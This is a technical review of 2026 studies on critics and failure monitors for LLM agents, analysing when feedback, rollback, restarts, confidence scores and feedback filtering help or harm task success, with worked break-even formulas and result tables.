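Someone has to check the complaints a filter withholds to find out how many are right. At a threshold of 0.8, the example filter withholds 110 complaints, of which 40 are right. Checking a random 50 of them would estimate that 36% share with a margin of error of about 13 points, before allowing for the small size of the group. A builder could also deliver a small random share of low-scoring complaints and compare the agent's results with and without them, which would measure their effect on the task as well as their accuracy. Neither method would reveal mistakes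 the critic never complained about, so the builder also needs some tasks with known faults, like Mohammadi's.

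## When accurate feedback still makes an agent worse

The break-even rule depends on how much a correct complaint helps an agent and how much a false alarm harms it. In February 2026, Vasudev and colleagues measured both effects by running the same agents on the same tasks with and without a critic. The critic was good at predicting failure, yet it lowered the agents' success rate in most of their tests, sometimes by more than 25 percentage points.

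### One critic, three agents

The critic had 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on steps from HotpotQA and GAIA runs. It predicted failure with an AUC of 0.94 on 21 new tasks. When the predicted chance of failure was above 0.6, the system either rolled back the agent's last action or sent the agent a warning. The warning contained the critic's prediction of failure and a request to reconsider, but no explanation of what was wrong. Agents had 15 actions per task, and the critic could intervene up to three times.

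The table shows average success rates, mostly over three runs. The calibrated versions apply temperature scaling to the critic's score before comparing it with 0.6.

| Benchmark and agent | No critic | Rollback | Rollback, calibrated | Warning | Warning, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
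| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% | 36.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 12.2% | 14.4% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.0% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 16.5% |

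MiniMax's losses are far too large to be noise, but most of the other differences could be, since the tests used only 100 tasks from HotpotQA, 30 from GAIA and 202 from ALFWorld. The best result, a gain of 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, has a one-sided p-value of 0.014. If that value is uncorrected, like those in the paper's tables, it is slightly above the 0.0125 threshold that the paper's correction for four comparisons would set.

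In the GA-Rollback experiments, a 14-billion-parameter agent completed 78% of its ALFWorld tasks on its own. The high failure rate discussed here is specific to one agent and set-up, including the limit on actions.

### When recoveries outweigh disruptions

Suppose an agent working alone fails $F$ of $N$ tasks and completes the other $S$. With the critic, it recovers $C$ of the failures but loses $B$ of the successes. The failure rate is $p = F/N$, the recovery rate is $r = C/F$ and the disruption rate is $d = B/S$. The change in the success rate is then

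$$\frac{C - B}{N} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

The break-even rule for a single complaint also applies to a whole system. The less often an agent fails, the higher the recovery rate must be relative to the disruption rate for feedback to help.

Vasudev and colleagues first tried the critic with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks. In this pilot, $p$ was about 89%, $r$ about 12% and $d$ about 56%. The cut-off is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so the critic should help. The expected gain is

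$$0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 \approx 0.045$$

or 4.5 points. The reported pilot gain was 4.7, and the difference is due to rounding.

Gains were smaller in the full run on 202 tasks, where rollback added 2.1 points without calibration and 1.1 with it. (The paper's text attributes the 4.7 to the full run as well, but its table does not.) Qwen also failed more often, 94% of the time. With the pilot's $r$ and $d$, that failure rate would imply a gain of about 8 points, roughly four times the larger actual gain. So $r$ and $d$ can vary for the same agent, and may change when the tasks get harder.

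The paper says that the condition correctly predicted the direction of the effect throughout. This agreement is guaranteed when all three rates come from the same runs, because $p > d/(r+d)$ is then equivalent to $C > B$. The condition makes a prediction only when someone applies the rates to new tasks, as with the pilot.

For HotpotQA, the recovery and disruption rates can be worked out from another result. Vasudev and colleagues calculated how often each agent would succeed if calibrated rollback were used only on runs that would otherwise fail. For Qwen this was 64.7%, compared with 57% without rollback, so rollback recovered 7.7 tasks in every 100. Qwen's actual success rate with rollback was 54.7%, so rollback must also have disrupted 10 tasks in every 100.

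| Agent on HotpotQA | Failure rate | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43% | 18% | 18% | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 16% | 9% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36% | 11% | 47% | 81% |

None of the agents failed often enough to benefit. The paper's combined counts of recoveries and disruptions for HotpotQA and GAIA can't be right as published. Recoveries outnumber disruptions for Qwen and GLM, even though their success fell, and the counts are nearly equal for MiniMax, which according to the text lost 7.3 tasks for each one it recovered.

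### What the threshold changed

With the threshold fixed at 0.6, temperature scaling works like a different threshold on the raw scores, which the fourth column below gives.

| Agent | Temperature | Calibration error, before and after | Raw score equivalent to 0.6 | Interventions per task, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 2.27 | 0.245, 0.136 | 0.72 | 2.36, 1.74 |
| GLM-4.7 | 8.81 | 0.355, 0.150 | 0.97 | 2.50, 0.73 |
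| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1.05 | 0.133, 0.129 | 0.60 | 2.78, 2.71 |

GLM received 71% fewer interventions after scaling, but its HotpotQA results were slightly worse. On ALFWorld, agents did better with uncalibrated scores in five of six comparisons, by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Each difference is within the noise, but the direction makes sense because when an agent fails about nine times in ten, most predictions of failure are right, and a stricter threshold mainly removes chances to recover.

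A direct test of the threshold used calibrated rollback with Qwen on 100 HotpotQA tasks. Without the critic, success was 57%.

| Threshold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 43% | 51% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

Every setting scored below the baseline. But if rollback changes the outcome of about 18 tasks in 100, as the rates above suggest, the margin of error on each difference from the baseline is about 8 points. Only the drops at 0.5 and 0.9 exceed that margin, and the drop at 0.9 barely does. The 0.6 setting scored 51% here but averaged 54.7% in the main experiments.

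The 48% success rate at a threshold of 0.9 is odd. At a threshold of 1, the critic would never intervene and success would match the 57% baseline, so it should approach that figure as the threshold rises. Either the 48% is partly bad luck, or the critic's most confident interventions were no safer than the rest.

Vasudev and colleagues also ran the control that the GA-Rollback experiments lacked, in which they intervened at random as often as the critic did. Random intervention gave 49.0%, compared with 51% for the critic in the sweep and 54.7% in the main runs. The critic's timing may have been a little better than chance, but not enough to offset the harm of intervening.

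### Why the filter did not help

The paper concludes that a threshold changes how often the critic intervenes but not the balance between $d$ and $r$. As a general claim, this is wrong. Let $a_F$ be the share of failing runs in which the critic intervenes and $a_S$ the share of successful ones. If an intervention recovers a failing run with probability $\rho$ and disrupts a successful one with probability $\delta$, then

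$$\frac{d}{r} = \frac{a_S}{a_F} \cdot \frac{\delta}{\rho}$$

A threshold has little effect on $\delta/\rho$, which depends mainly on the intervention and the agent, but a good filter lowers $a_S/a_F$. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.3$, the cut-off is 60% if the critic intervenes in every run. It drops to 18% if the critic intervenes in 70% of failing runs and 10% of successful ones.

So an AUC of 0.94 should have helped, but in practice the critic intervened much less selectively than that figure implies. In one HotpotQA run with Qwen, it intervened three or more times on 78 of the 100 tasks, although the agent alone would have failed only 42. At least 36 of the 58 tasks the agent could have completed therefore received three or more interventions, which suggests that the critic's scores were uncalibrated. The critic recovered 7 tasks that the agent would have failed and disrupted 11 that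 it would have completed.

One explanation is that the critic interrupts the agent when it is about to answer correctly. In every case where an intervention turned success into failure, the agent on its own would have had the right answer within its first two steps. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer at once, but the critic objected. The agent started searching, the critic objected again, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax, the share of HotpotQA tasks that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

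At that point the critic has seen little more than a question and a short answer. But its AUC covers steps from all stages of a run. A run that succeeds immediately contributes only one or two steps, while a failing run can contribute 15, so length alone may reveal much of the outcome. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) found this with failure monitors for robots. One monitor's AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when it was scored only on the early part of each run.

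The AUC may also partly reflect task difficulty, as it can for verifiers of coding agents. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) gives an example in which an agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A score that only identifies the hard tasks has an AUC of 0.90. Of 50 hard tasks, 45 fail, so raising an alarm on every one is correct 90% of the time. But restarting all 50 would again produce about five successes, so the agent would gain nothing overall.

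They found something similar in real coding runs by seven models. A score based only on how often other models failed a task had an AUC of 0.92. Classifiers that read the run reached about 0.62 and added nothing measurable once task difficulty and the model's general ability were known. Those classifiers were much weaker than the HotpotQA critic, so the finding may not carry over. But the HotpotQA critic was tested on only 21 tasks, so much of its score could come from telling hard questions from easy ones, and nobody has reported its AUC within a single task.

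Delaying the first intervention worked on HotpotQA, where early interventions did the damage, but not on ALFWorld, where they produced the gains. On HotpotQA, allowing interventions only after step 5 gave 53.0%, about as good as the best threshold. On ALFWorld, the same rule wiped out the gains, leaving Qwen at 4.3% with rollback and 5.8% with warnings.

### The content of the feedback

The interventions also gave the agents very little to work with, because a forecast of failure doesn't identify any error. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, studied systems that return execution errors to an agent and let it try again. On multi-hop questions with search, this fixed 24.2% of the failures that had left a visible error and only 1.5% of the others.

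Vasudev and colleagues replaced the fixed warning with a message generated by the agent's own model. Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its baseline, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. When they removed the text, Qwen scored 52.0% in the warning condition. This is puzzling because a warning with no text should leave the agent's run unchanged and give about 57%. Chance or some side effect of the critic's code could explain the gap.

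A 14-billion-parameter critic trained the same way had a lower AUC (0.905), and the best of four versions reached 0.927. This suggests that the training data, rather than model size, limited its predictions. The comparison does not show what a strong critic could do with specific advice.

In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring system on software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The system uses fixed rules to detect trouble, such as repeated actions or skipped tests, then gets advice on the next step from a stronger model. They compared it with standard messages triggered by the same rules, and with advice from the stronger model every five steps.

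| Feedback | DeepSeek-V3, recovered and lost | Gemini 2.5 Flash, recovered and lost | MiniMax-M2.5, recovered and lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard message when a rule fires | 25, 16 | 28, 13 | 15, 15 |
| Specific advice every five steps | 35, 16 | 42, 11 | 22, 17 |
| Specific advice when a rule fires | 33, 2 | 38, 2 | 21, 7 |

A good filter should prevent more losses than recoveries. The last two rows show that intervening only when a rule fired prevented nine to 14 losses for each agent, but also one to four recoveries. The first row shows that the rules alone were not enough. With the full system, MiniMax-M2.5 gained 5.5 points overall, although an earlier version of that agent had collapsed on HotpotQA.

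These are single runs, and some tasks would change outcome on a rerun anyway. The rules also use no confidence score, so the result is better evidence for selective feedback in general than for a threshold on a critic's confidence.

### The same alarms with a different response

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of restarting an agent after the same alarms. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor on coding runs and chose its threshold by the share of successful runs it could interrupt, either 10% or 25%. After an alarm, the agent restarted the task either from nothing (a cold restart) or with access to the code edits from the interrupted run, which it could inspect and decide whether to use.

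Qwen3.6-27B completed 333 of 500 runs alone, a failure rate of 33%. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Restart and false-alarm limit | Recovered | Lost | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, 10% | 15 | 12 | 9% | 4% | 29% |
| Cold, 25% | 23 | 22 | 14% | 7% | 32% |
| With earlier edits, 10% | 21 | 5 | 13% | 2% | 11% |
| With earlier edits, 25% | 33 | 7 | 20% | 2% | 10% |

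The threshold did shift the balance for cold restarts. Restarting every run would change nothing on average, so the cut-off with no filter equals the failure rate, 33%. The cut-off falls to 32% with the looser limit and 29% with the stricter one, but these differences amount to only a handful of runs. Offering the earlier edits had a much larger effect because it made false alarms far less damaging. Vasudev and colleagues were therefore wrong that a threshold can't change the balance, although the intervention did matter more in this experiment, as they had claimed.

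With the earlier edits available, the looser limit added 5.2 points and the stricter one 3.2. With cold restarts, the looser limit added 0.2 points and the stricter one 0.6. A builder who had tuned the limit using cold restarts would have picked the stricter one, which was the wrong choice for the better system, which had the earlier edits.

Some systems use an alarm only to stop the run. Stopping can't rescue a failing run, so the success rate can only fall, but the saving in computation may be worth it. At a 5% limit, Wang and colleagues saved 20% of the agent's tokens. *Learn then Bet* (2026) reports a 34% saving with a 14% false-alarm rate, using a small coding agent.

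When an agent seldom fails, false alarms can cancel out the whole benefit of detecting failures. The robot policies in *RESCUE* failed 11–14% of the time. If each alarm triggered a stop and reset, even a detector that caught every failure immediately would lose more than it saved once it interrupted more than 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. A real monitor set to interrupt 5% of successful runs interrupted about 7%. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues instead chose thresholds to minimise overall loss, five of eight configurations produced no alarms.

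### Predicting whether an intervention will help

An agent's run can be likely to fail because of a mistake that is easy to fix, or because nothing can save it. Lin and colleagues define the advantage of an intervention as the expected result with it minus the expected result without it. A failure score estimates only the expected result without the intervention.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen step, then tried continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting from that same point. Among steps with a failure score above 0.7, handing the task over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and no threshold on the score could separate the two groups. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

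They then changed only the training labels, keeping the inputs and the type of model the same. Regret, the average shortfall from the best available option, was 0.51 with labels for failure and 0.09 with labels for the result of intervening. On this scale, success scores 1 and failure scores −1, before small deductions for steps and handovers.

These tests used a perfect expert. In live runs on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the expert, a controller trained on the results of each option handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%, while one that relied on the failure score handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. Producing the labels requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. Gains were small on arithmetic and HotpotQA questions, where the intervention was only a second look by the same model. Even so, the results support training a critique filter on usefulness instead of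 correctness.

### Perfect prediction and a second attempt

Even with a perfect failure predictor, the original rollback would have helped little. The table compares it with running the agent twice and always picking the better result.

| Agent on HotpotQA | Alone | Rollback only on runs that would fail | Better of two finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
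| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Perfect prediction adds 4 to 8 points, and perfect selection adds 7 to 11. The paper's text gives 11 to 17 for selection, but its table doesn't support that range. The gain of 4 to 8 points is a limit on this kind of rollback, not on critics in general, since Liu and colleagues' system gained up to 15 points on software tasks.

The second attempt is a useful comparison because it involves no feedback. If both attempts were ordinary runs, as the description implies, a fresh start solved 26% of the tasks Qwen had failed, 23% of GLM's and 31% of MiniMax's. Rollback recovered 18%, 16% and 11% respectively, so failing agents did better when they started again than when they were told to reconsider.

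Choosing between finished attempts also avoids disruption, since a correct answer stays available. But it requires a second run and a way to recognise the better result. It is not clear that the critic could do this. When only one of the two attempts had succeeded, it picked the right one in seven of 11 cases for GLM and two of eight for Qwen. Verifiers trained for this task, such as SWE-RM, have done better when choosing among many attempts.

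### A pilot before deployment

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot that runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic to estimate $p$, $r$ and $d$. They recommend deploying the critic only if $p$ is comfortably above the cut-off. The tasks need known outcomes, and the pilot must use the intervention and threshold planned for deployment.

A 50-task pilot can detect a large drop in performance. At MiniMax's HotpotQA rates, it would show about two recoveries and 15 disruptions. For Qwen, it would show about four and five, which are too close to tell whether feedback helps or hurts. Reliably detecting Qwen's loss of 2.3 points would take more than 2,000 tasks.

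The ALFWorld pilot is weaker evidence than its result suggests. Its rates are consistent with about 16 recoveries and nine disruptions in 150 runs, three on each task. If the critic had no effect on average, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 23% of the time. The estimate of $d$ comes from only 16 successful runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between a third and three-quarters.

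An agent's results vary between runs even without a critic. Qwen's results on HotpotQA differed between two attempts on about 22 tasks in 100. A builder who runs each task only once with the critic and once without will count some of that variation as recoveries and disruptions. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend several paired runs per task.

Small pilots can work well when the options differ a lot. Jin and colleagues used 20 labelled tasks per benchmark to choose between a cheaper and a stronger model. This did better than always using the stronger model, and it cost less. Attempts to choose task by task did not beat a simple fixed configuration.

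A pilot's result may not hold for a different agent. Wang and colleagues gave two coding agents written feedback from the same critic, based on Claude Sonnet 4. The feedback raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4%, but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%.

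## Alternatives to discarding feedback

A filter with a threshold of 0.8 delivers a complaint scored 0.81 and withholds one scored 0.79, although the two are almost equally likely to be right. A system could instead keep uncertain feedback and limit the harm it can do by showing the agent the score, giving the feedback less weight in training, checking it another way, or training the agent to respond to it better. Researchers tested all four approaches in 2026, but none of the five studies below compares its method with a filter that uses the same scores.

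### Showing the agent the score

In *CALVERT* (Vinod, Ding and Stengel-Eskin, 2026), agents that answer questions by searching documents receive scores for their draft answers. A planner splits each question into smaller ones. The agent drafts an answer to each, then accepts it, searches for more evidence, rewrites it from the evidence it has, or splits the question further. Before each choice, the system adds four scores to the prompt. Two measure the model's confidence in its answer, one from asking it directly and one from how often repeated samples agree. A separate verifier checks the answer's claims against the retrieved text and provides the other two, which are the average support across claims and the support for the weakest claim.

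The agent sees every score, with no cut-off, and a low one serves as criticism. In one example, the agent had to find who played Michael J. Fox's girlfriend in *Back to the Future*. Without scores, it accepted Elisabeth Shue, who took over the part in the sequel. With scores, it drafted an answer naming Lea Thompson, saw that the weakest claim scored only 0.35, and kept working until it reached Claudia Wells, with a score of 0.93.

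The table shows how the scores changed the results on 300 questions per benchmark, with 95% intervals in brackets. WiTQA has simple factual questions, and those in the other three benchmarks need several facts.

| Benchmark | Mistral-24B, F1 | Mistral-24B, actions per question | Qwen3-32B, F1 | Qwen3-32B, actions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −2.7 (−5.4 to −0.1) | −2.61 | +1.4 (−0.7 to +3.6) | −1.26 |
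| 2WikiMultihopQA | +2.8 (−0.6 to +6.1) | −0.60 | +3.7 (+1.0 to +6.6) | −1.87 |
| MuSiQue | +2.0 (−2.0 to +5.9) | +0.23 | −0.2 (−3.1 to +2.6) | −0.64 |
| WiTQA | +1.7 (−0.5 to +4.1) | +0.30 | +4.7 (+1.2 to +8.4) | +0.25 |

F1 rose in six of the eight comparisons, but only two of the gains and one of the losses are clearly more than noise. The agents mostly took fewer actions on the harder questions and searched more often on WiTQA, where they had relied too much on memory. Despite the fewer actions, producing the scores multiplied total computation by 2.6 to 3.5 on the two benchmarks where the researchers measured it.

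Some of the effect may come from the instructions rather than the scores. The prompt with scores instructed the agent to accept an answer when confidence was high and the evidence supported it, while the prompt without scores instructed it only to accept an answer it believed was correct.

Showing the agent only some of the scores could be worse than showing it none. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen3-32B had an F1 of 66.0 with no scores and 69.7 with all four, but 60.4 with only the evidence scores and 39.2 with only the confidence scores. In the confidence-only version, the agent kept rewriting answers and splitting questions until it ran out of actions. The system calculated confidence before any search and never updated it, so the agent may have been trying to raise a score that its actions couldn't affect.

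The closest thing to a comparison between a threshold and a confidence score in the prompt comes from Vinod and colleagues. They replaced the search rules of five existing systems with such a score and tested them on 100 HotpotQA questions. Three of the systems, TARG, SeaKR and SUGAR, normally search when a measure of uncertainty crosses a threshold. With the new score, F1 rose by 15.4 points for TARG and 7.8 for SeaKR, and fell by 1.0 for SUGAR. But the experiment changed both the score and how the system used it. TARG's threshold was also set to search on only 40% of questions, and the new version took 36 more actions in total, so part of its gain may come from searching more.

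The method also needs an agent that can use the scores. Adding them to Qwen3-8B's prompt gave worse results than leaving them out, though the paper gives no figures. Vinod and colleagues fixed this by training the model on 1,600 HotpotQA questions with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward rose with answer quality and fell with each extra action. These are the F1 scores on 200 other questions.

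| Model | Untrained, no scores | Trained without scores | Trained with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6 | 39.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 39.2 | 40.8 | 44.1 |

Training alone barely helped, so the agents seem to have learned something useful from the scores. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 200 questions and no reported confidence intervals.

For a written critique, the equivalent would be a note such as "this advice has a 60% chance of being right". CalVerT does not test this, and such a note may be harder for the agent to use. When an evidence score is low, the obvious next step is to search again, but an agent given detailed advice with a 60% label still has to decide whether to follow it. The earlier experiments with invented evidence showed that persuasive wording can sway a model even when the advice is wrong.

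### Giving uncertain feedback less weight

A training process can give a doubtful critique less weight, such as 30%, whereas an agent has to either follow it or not. Wei and colleagues, whose entropy-based confidence score appeared earlier, use this kind of weighting in a system called COSE (May 2026). In COSE, one model writes practice questions, screens them, answers them and judges the answers. Its judgements serve as rewards, so if the model approves its own wrong answer, training reinforces the mistake.

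COSE multiplies each training update for an answer by a weight:

$$w = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0.1,\ v \cdot c_V \cdot c_J)\bigr)$$

Here $v$ is the quality score that the model gave the question during screening, $c_V$ is its confidence in that score, and $c_J$ is its confidence in its judgement of the answer. Updates for writing questions use the same formula without $c_J$.

In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly works out a train's speed. The three values are 0.78, 0.91 and 0.94, and their product gives a weight of 0.67. In another, the model is asked how long it takes to fill a 240-litre tank that gains 12 litres a minute and leaks 4 litres a minute. It answers 20 minutes instead of 30, and the judge leans slightly towards approval. The values are 0.51, 0.62 and 0.31, whose product is 0.098, so the floor raises the weight to 0.1. The mistaken approval therefore has about a seventh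 of the influence of the correct one.

A filter would set every weight to either 0 or 1. The floor of 0.1 lets correct feedback have some effect even when its confidence score is too low. However, ten wrong judgements at the floor can together affect the model as much as one at full weight. The formula also multiplies three numbers, so moderate values can produce a low weight. For example, three values of 0.7 give a weight of only 0.34.

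The tank example is hard to reconcile with COSE's entropy formula, which pushes most confidence scores close to 1. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an average score of 0.31 would require the model to be as uncertain at every position as if it were choosing evenly among more than 3,000 tokens. In practice, the weight probably depends mostly on the quality score $v$ and hardly at all on confidence.

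COSE uses confidence both to weight updates and to choose which stored questions to practise again. It favours questions that it screened confidently and answers correctly about half the time. Wei and colleagues removed parts of COSE one at a time to see which mattered.

| Version | Qwen3-0.6B, maths | Qwen3-0.6B, code | Llama-3.2-3B, maths | Llama-3.2-3B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6 | 44.1 | 48.0 | 54.0 |
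| Full COSE | 79.6 | 48.3 | 81.4 | 54.5 |
| Without weighted updates | 69.3 | 45.1 | 68.9 | 50.4 |
| Without confidence in question choice | 72.8 | 47.1 | 73.2 | 52.2 |

Removing the weights hurt results most in every column. However, a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, graded the maths and general reasoning answers, and some of its grades are not credible. It gave the trained 0.6-billion-parameter model 83% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the untrained 4-billion-parameter model 85%. Both scores are far too high for models of this size, so the maths columns, which it also graded, are weak evidence too.

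The code scores are more trustworthy because they come from running tests. On code, the weights added three to four points. Training Llama without them left it worse than before training, so for Llama the weights mainly prevented damage. It is unclear whether the version trained without the weights dropped only the confidence terms or the quality score $v$ as well. Replacing entropy with other measures of confidence changed Qwen's code score by less than 0.6 points, which would make sense if confidence had little effect on the weights.

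The ablation compares giving uncertain feedback reduced weight with giving all feedback equal weight. Equal weighting did worse, but the ablation doesn't test whether discarding the uncertain feedback would have worked best.

### Checking the uncertain cases

Checking uncertain feedback replaces the doubtful judgement with a better one. The cascade in *Trust or Escalate* passes a question to a stronger judge. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses a real experiment as the check.

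One agent proposes changes to machine-learning programs. Finding out whether a change helps can require training and testing a model, which takes a lot of computation. The agent's critics predict from a short description whether a change would improve the result, leave it the same or make it worse. They were trained on data that included the measured outcomes of about 26,500 earlier changes. On 1,500 other changes, the critics were right 61% and 63% of the time, compared with 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

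To use a critic as a source of rewards, the system runs it 16 times on each idea and counts the votes. It accepts the most common prediction if at most three votes differ from it, and otherwise runs the experiment. On the benchmark, this rule caught about 70% of the critic's errors by testing about 30% of the ideas. Testing 30% at random would catch only 30% of the errors.

The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with the critics' accuracy. If they are wrong about 38 ideas in 100, catching 70% of those errors with 30 tests would mean they were wrong about 27 of the 30 ideas tested. Guessing at random among three outcomes would get about 20 of the 30 wrong. The majority of 16 votes is probably more accurate than a single prediction, which would leave fewer errors to catch.

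Bai and colleagues then trained models to propose better ideas, with a budget of 10,000 experiments. The system had to test 36.3% of the ideas, somewhat more than on the benchmark, where a different model had written the ideas. It made about 110 training updates within the budget, compared with about 40 when it tested every idea. The table shows average scores across 11 areas of machine learning.

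| Model that proposes ideas | Untrained | Trained, every idea tested | Trained, only split votes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.75 | 19.57 | 25.21 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 18.67 | 19.29 | 24.55 |

For each model, testing only split votes did better in seven of the 11 areas and worse in four. The benefit of the extra updates evidently outweighed the harm from the critic's confident errors, which went straight into training. This comparison counts only experiments, but the critic also had to write more than 4,000 critiques per update, 16 for each of 256 ideas. The method therefore saves money only if experiments cost far more than critiques.

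Checking a complaint instead of discarding it also produces a label that can improve the critic. In a separate test on four tasks, the two critics picked which ideas to try and learned from the results as they went. Final results improved for both critics on all four tasks with one training method, but in only four of the eight critic-task pairs with another.

The break-even rule extends to checks. Suppose a check costs $k$ and always gives the correct answer. With $b$, $h$ and $p$ as in that rule, checking first and then delivering only confirmed complaints gains $pb - k$ on average. This beats withholding the complaint if $pb > k$, and beats delivering it unchecked if $(1-p)h > k$. The system should therefore check when

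$$\frac{k}{b} < p < 1 - \frac{k}{h}$$

and deliver complaints above this range and withhold those below it. With $b = h = 1$ and $k = 0.2$, the range is 0.2 to 0.8.

In the example of 200 complaints, the best filter for $b = h = 1$ had a threshold of 0.8 and a net benefit of 70. It withheld 110 complaints, of which 40 were right. Checking all 110 would recover a benefit of 40 and subtract 22 for the checks, raising the total to 88. If each check subtracted 0.4 instead of 0.2, only the 55 complaints that scored between 0.5 and 0.8 would be worth checking, and the total would rise by 3. If each check subtracted 0.5 or more, none would be worthwhile.

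### Keeping critiques that led to a right answer

When the right answers are known, a system can judge a critique by whether the model answers correctly after reading it. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* to train a strong model with critiques from a weaker one. The strong model answers a question, the weak model critiques the answer, and the strong model revises it. The system keeps the critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

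The method needs both conditions. If the first answer was already right, an irrelevant critique could pass the first condition because the model might keep its answer. Checking the first condition requires an answer key or a program that can test the result. Without one, a model would have to judge whether the revision was correct, and its judgement could be as unreliable as the critique. This limits the method's use for its stated purpose of supervising models on tasks too hard for the supervisor to judge.

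This method still filters critiques, but by their results instead of a confidence score. It also discards good advice that the strong model failed to follow.

The next step, called distillation, teaches the model to behave without the critique as it would have with it. For a question $x$, an original answer $y$ and a critique $f$, training minimises

$$\sum_t \text{KL}\Bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

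Training reduces the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first distribution is the model's next-token prediction without the critique, and the second is its prediction with the critique, which stays fixed as the target. After training, the model needs no critic, so there is no live feedback to filter.

Before training anything, Jin and colleagues tested how much the quality of a critique matters. The 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 answered each question up to 16 times, and a 3.8-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques. The table shows how often at least one of 16 final answers was right on the hardest part of GPQA and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. In the last three rows, they used a single critique for all 16 answers to a question. The "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer right, if one existed, and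 the "worst" was one that had turned a right answer wrong.

| Critique | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A separate one for each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Best | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Random | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Worst | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On GPQA, scores were nine points higher with the best critiques than with the worst, which were no better than having no critique. On IFEval, even the worst critiques raised scores by ten points over having no critique. Much of that gain may come from the chance to revise, because the baseline had no second draft. With only one answer per question, separate critiques raised accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval.

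Training on the selected critiques gave mixed results. Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%, and it ended at 68.7% after dipping to 64.8% midway. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 GPQA questions, then fell back to 39.3%. Quoting the peak exaggerates the gain, because the researchers used the same questions to find the peak and to report it. They also did not train a model on unselected critiques, so the results do not show how much the selection helped.

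### Training the agent to use feedback

An agent that accepted correct complaints and ignored false alarms would not need a filter. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train both the critic and the agent for customer-service tasks such as exchanging an order. The critic reviews each action before the agent carries it out, so a false alarm adds a round of revision but doesn't undo finished work the way it does in GA-Rollback.

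Several models with access to the intended solution first label each action in 2,500 runs as right or wrong and explain why. The critic learns to reproduce these judgements using only the information available to the agent at that point. The system then runs the tasks again with this critic and trains the agent on the successful runs.

Training made the critic raise far fewer false alarms. Based on the published shares, GPT-4.1 objected to about 66% of the correct actions it reviewed, compared with 18% for the trained 4-billion-parameter critic and 15% for the 8-billion one. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, average success across four domains was 31.7% without a critic, 22.8% with GPT-4.1 as critic, and 31.8% with the trained 4-billion-parameter critic. That critic did make the agent more consistent, raising the estimated chance of success in all four runs of the same task from 11.5% to 15.9%.

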